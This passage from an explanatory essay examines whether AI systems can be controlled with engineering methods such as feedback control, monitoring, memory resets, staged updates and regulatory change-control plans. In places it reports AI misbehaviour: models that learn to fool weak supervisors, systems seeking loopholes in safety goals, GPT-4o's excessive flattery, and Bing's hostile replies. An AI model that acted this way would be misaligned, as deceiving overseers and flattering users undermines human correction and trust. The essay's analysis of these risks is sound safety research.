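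In *Controlling Chaos Using Edge Computing Hardware*, Kent, Barbosa and Gauthier (2024) tried to control a chaotic electronic circuit. They disturbed the circuit at random and fitted a small model to its responses. Their controller used the model to cancel what the circuit would have done on its own, then added a correction proportional to the remaining error. They compared it with a linear controller based on the assumption that the voltage would barely change between measurements.

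| Task | Error of linear controller | Error of non-linear controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the voltage at zero | 2.61 mV | 1.65 mV |
| Hold it at either of two other steady values | 1.67 mV | 1.65 mV |
| Follow a random signal | 25.10 mV | 14.23 mV |

The non-linear controller had no real advantage in the second task, because the circuit behaves almost linearly near those steady values. It helped most when the voltage had to move through regions where the circuit behaves differently. Speed also mattered. The controller updated every 5 millionths of a second, while the circuit changed over about 24 millionths. Kent and colleagues warn that control can fail if a delay is as long as the time chaos takes to scramble the signal.

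A controller of this kind could fit a new model when the system it controls changes. *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (2023) estimates that a related method needs about 10,000 measurements, few enough for it to relearn a machine's behaviour after damage. During those measurements, however, the controller uses a model that is no longer correct.

### Do learning systems meet the requirements?

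For a language model, measurement is the easiest requirement. A program can record every token and action, and engineers can read every number inside the model, which nobody can do with a brain. Judging the records in time is harder. If an agent acts every two seconds and a human reviewer needs a minute to judge an action, the agent will have taken 30 more actions before the reviewer can object. An automatic monitor is faster, but it has to recognise harmful actions.

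Engineers can also quickly stop the program or block an action. This controls whether the system acts, which helps prevent harm but doesn't improve what the system does. Retraining can change what it does, but takes much longer and can also affect unrelated behaviour, as the insecure-code experiment showed.

A good local model and a known target are the hardest requirements to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that developers still have no dependable way to make AI systems behave as intended, or to explain why a system gave a particular answer. It also notes that training goals only partly match what developers want. Kent and colleagues could write their target as a voltage, but nobody can write "helpful and harmless" as a number, so developers rely on substitutes such as users' ratings. A system can score well on these while becoming less helpful or more harmful.

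### Are deep learning systems too complex for ordinary engineering?

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, like markets, ecosystems and cities. By this he meant systems of many interacting parts that adapt to their surroundings and to one another. Attempts to control them often backfire. For example, when a city builds a road to relieve congestion, the new road can attract enough drivers to bring the congestion back.

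Steinhardt thought that three standard engineering remedies would not be enough. Making each part reliable doesn't help if the trouble comes from how the parts respond to each other. Dividing the system into modules fails if the modules adapt to one another and the boundaries between them break down. Redundancy can even make control harder. For example, closing one street moves traffic to the next. Similarly, neural networks often contain several copies of the same function, so removing one may change little.

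He also worried that such systems develop goals nobody gave them, as an ant colony finds food although each ant follows simple rules. Self-preservation and growth are common examples in organisations. His proposed measures follow from these comparisons:

- Supervise a model well from the beginning, because one that learns under weak supervision may learn to fool its supervisors and then improve as they do.
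- Train models to stop pursuing an aim after a certain point.
- Avoid feedback loops that reinforce themselves, such as a model rapidly improving its own abilities.
- Use a variety of models, so that they don't all fail in the same way.
- Make a small system safe before enlarging it, and leave some systems unbuilt.

These precautions are sensible, but Steinhardt reached them by analogy and did not test them. Most of his examples also describe a single intervention, whereas a controller measures the result and tries again. Stockholm tested a congestion charge in the first half of 2006 and made it permanent in August 2007. Drivers adapted to the charge too, as the planners wanted, and it cut traffic across the city boundary by about a fifth.

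A more basic objection is that non-linear systems can often be understood through their parts. Epidemic models divide people into susceptible, infected and recovered. The number of new infections depends on the number of susceptible people multiplied by the number infected, which makes the model non-linear, but it still follows from simple assumptions about individual encounters. If each case infects three others when everyone is susceptible, the model shows that the outbreak will start to shrink once less than a third of the population is susceptible. Breaking a system into parts goes wrong only if the modeller then adds up their effects as though the parts did not interact.

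This answers the claim that studying the parts must fail, but it doesn't show that the parts of a neural network will be as easy to identify as infected people. Steinhardt's example from the Covid-19 pandemic is also harder to dismiss. People became more careful when cases rose and relaxed when cases fell, so each infected person kept infecting about one other. Many policies had surprisingly little effect. Adaptation made the number of new infections per infected person easier to forecast but harder to change. Prediction therefore doesn't guarantee control, although control doesn't require long-range prediction.

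### Is it enough to know a system's goals?

In the chess example, a player who knows that the program is trying to win can predict the result without predicting the moves. If engineers knew that a capable AI system had good goals, perhaps they could similarly trust its results without forecasting its behaviour.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this. They agree that nobody needs to predict every action, but they say that safety still requires predicting whether the results will fall within an acceptable set. In their view, knowledge of goals can't replace that prediction, whatever one means by a goal:

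- If a goal is a summary of what a system tends to do, then knowing the goal already requires predicting the behaviour.
- If training produces the goal, engineers can't be sure which goal it produced. A robot that learns to find a red square in a maze may have learned to like red, and may paint the floor red if it gets some paint.
- If engineers wrote the goal directly into the system, knowing it would help, but nobody builds the most capable systems this way.

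Research at Google DeepMind shows that even an exactly known goal may not be enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average result. Observers know this goal and have watched the AI treat ordinary patients, for whom the first treatment works 40 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Its past choices are consistent with at least two sets of beliefs about them:

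| The AI's beliefs | First treatment works | Second treatment works | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 20% | 80% | Second |
| Version B | 80% | 40% | First |

To predict the AI's choice, observers would need to know its beliefs as well as its goal. Bellot and colleagues also show that past behaviour sometimes allows observers to rule out certain actions, even if they can't tell which of the others the AI will choose. They call this weak predictability. It would be enough for safety if observers could rule out the dangerous actions. But the proof assumes that the AI chooses the best action according to its beliefs, and real systems make mistakes.

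Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that reliable prediction may be impossible, because no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation in advance. They conclude that no simple method can predict whether a system will act safely, since the system could apply such a method to itself and skip the deliberation.

Some general features of a system's behavior can be predicted even when its exact output can't. A chess program can't determine its next move before it has done the calculation, but the move will be legal because the program's code considers only legal moves. Similarly, if an agent has no access to a bank account, anyone can predict that it won't transfer money from that account, however long it deliberates. These predictions follow from limits on what the system can do, so they don't require anyone to work out its reasoning in advance.

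Adding a safety goal to a system's main goal is a weaker kind of limit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that the two goals are likely to conflict, and that a capable system would then look for loopholes in the safety goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes to avoid goals altogether by training a system only to make accurate predictions. It argues that serious harm takes many coordinated steps, which a system without a goal would produce only by an extremely unlikely accident. If a disaster needed 20 separate wrong answers, and each had an independent one in ten chance, the odds would be one in 10²⁰. But a single bias could produce all 20 errors together. The argument therefore needs an assurance that training doesn't make such coordinated errors more common, which the paper includes as a condition.

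Knowing a system's goals is useful because it helps people predict results, so it doesn't replace prediction. How far ahead people must predict depends on whether they can correct mistakes. An agent that drafts emails for approval needs little forecasting, while one that can delete a company's only backup needs a reliable forecast before it acts.

### Restricting memory and adaptation

Engineers can also make the system itself easier to control by limiting what it remembers and how it changes. The simplest restriction is to keep the weights fixed after release. Earlier test results then still apply to the same function, and any change in behaviour must come from the inputs or from stored information. However, the model can't learn from its mistakes or from events after its training. Developers partly make up for this by giving it search tools and notes, which restore some of the memory and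 adaptation that fixing the weights removed.

Memory resets make separate sessions comparable. If an agent starts each task from the same state and users ask for similar things, a thousand test sessions provide evidence about the next thousand. A reset can also stop a slow drift. The adaptive controller that failed after 1,170 time units would have stayed stable if an engineer had reset its gain to zero every 500. After each reset, though, its error would have jumped from below 0.1 to about 2 while it relearned the right gain.

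Forgetting has a similar drawback for users of a language model, who have to repeat the lost information. It can also cause wrong answers where the model would otherwise have been right, as it did in some of the conversations with blanked replies. Selective deletion would preserve more of the benefit of memory, but someone has to decide which memories are harmful.

Limits on session length have been a useful quick fix. In February 2023 Microsoft restricted its new Bing chatbot to five exchanges per conversation after users reported strange and hostile replies. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit had little effect on most users, and Microsoft raised it over the following months. The same limit would make a present-day coding agent almost useless, because the agent may need hundreds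 of steps to finish one task.

In a staged update, a developer gives a new version to a few users first and keeps the old one ready. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and sends 1 per cent of them to the new version. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand will appear about ten times a day, but a fault that affects one in a million will appear about once every 100 days, so a short trial will probably miss it. A longer trial would catch more faults but delay improvements, including security fixes.

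Someone also has to look for the right fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. Trials with a small number of users had looked good, and OpenAI went ahead even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had not predicted the problem, but it limited the damage by restoring an earlier version within days.

### How the rules treat adaptation after release

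The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change during use. The word "may" means that a system with fixed weights can still count as AI.

Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn, such as some of those used in hiring or policing, to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Suppose a program sends more police to one district, and they record more crimes there because they are present to see them. If the program learns from those records, it will send even more police. The rule addresses this type of feedback loop, but not every way a learning system might drift.

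The Act also lets such systems change without a new assessment if the developer specified the changes in advance and included them in the original assessment. Other substantial changes require a new assessment. The Act doesn't make clear whether an agent with fixed weights and a growing file of notes "continues to learn", although experiments have shown that notes can change an agent's behaviour considerably.

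The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. In 2019 it observed that the AI devices it had authorised typically had algorithms locked before sale. Congress gave a legal basis to "predetermined change control plans" in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The changes can include automatic updates, but the device must keep its intended use.

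A plan might allow a program that detects strokes to retrain on scans from new machines, provided it still finds at least a stated share of strokes in a fixed test set. Like the upper limit on the adaptive controller's gain, this keeps changes within a range that someone has checked. However, an improvement nobody foresaw may have to wait for a new application. The approach also requires a narrow task and a measurable standard of success. A stroke detector has both, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant would have to specify acceptable changes for tasks that its users haven't thought of yet.
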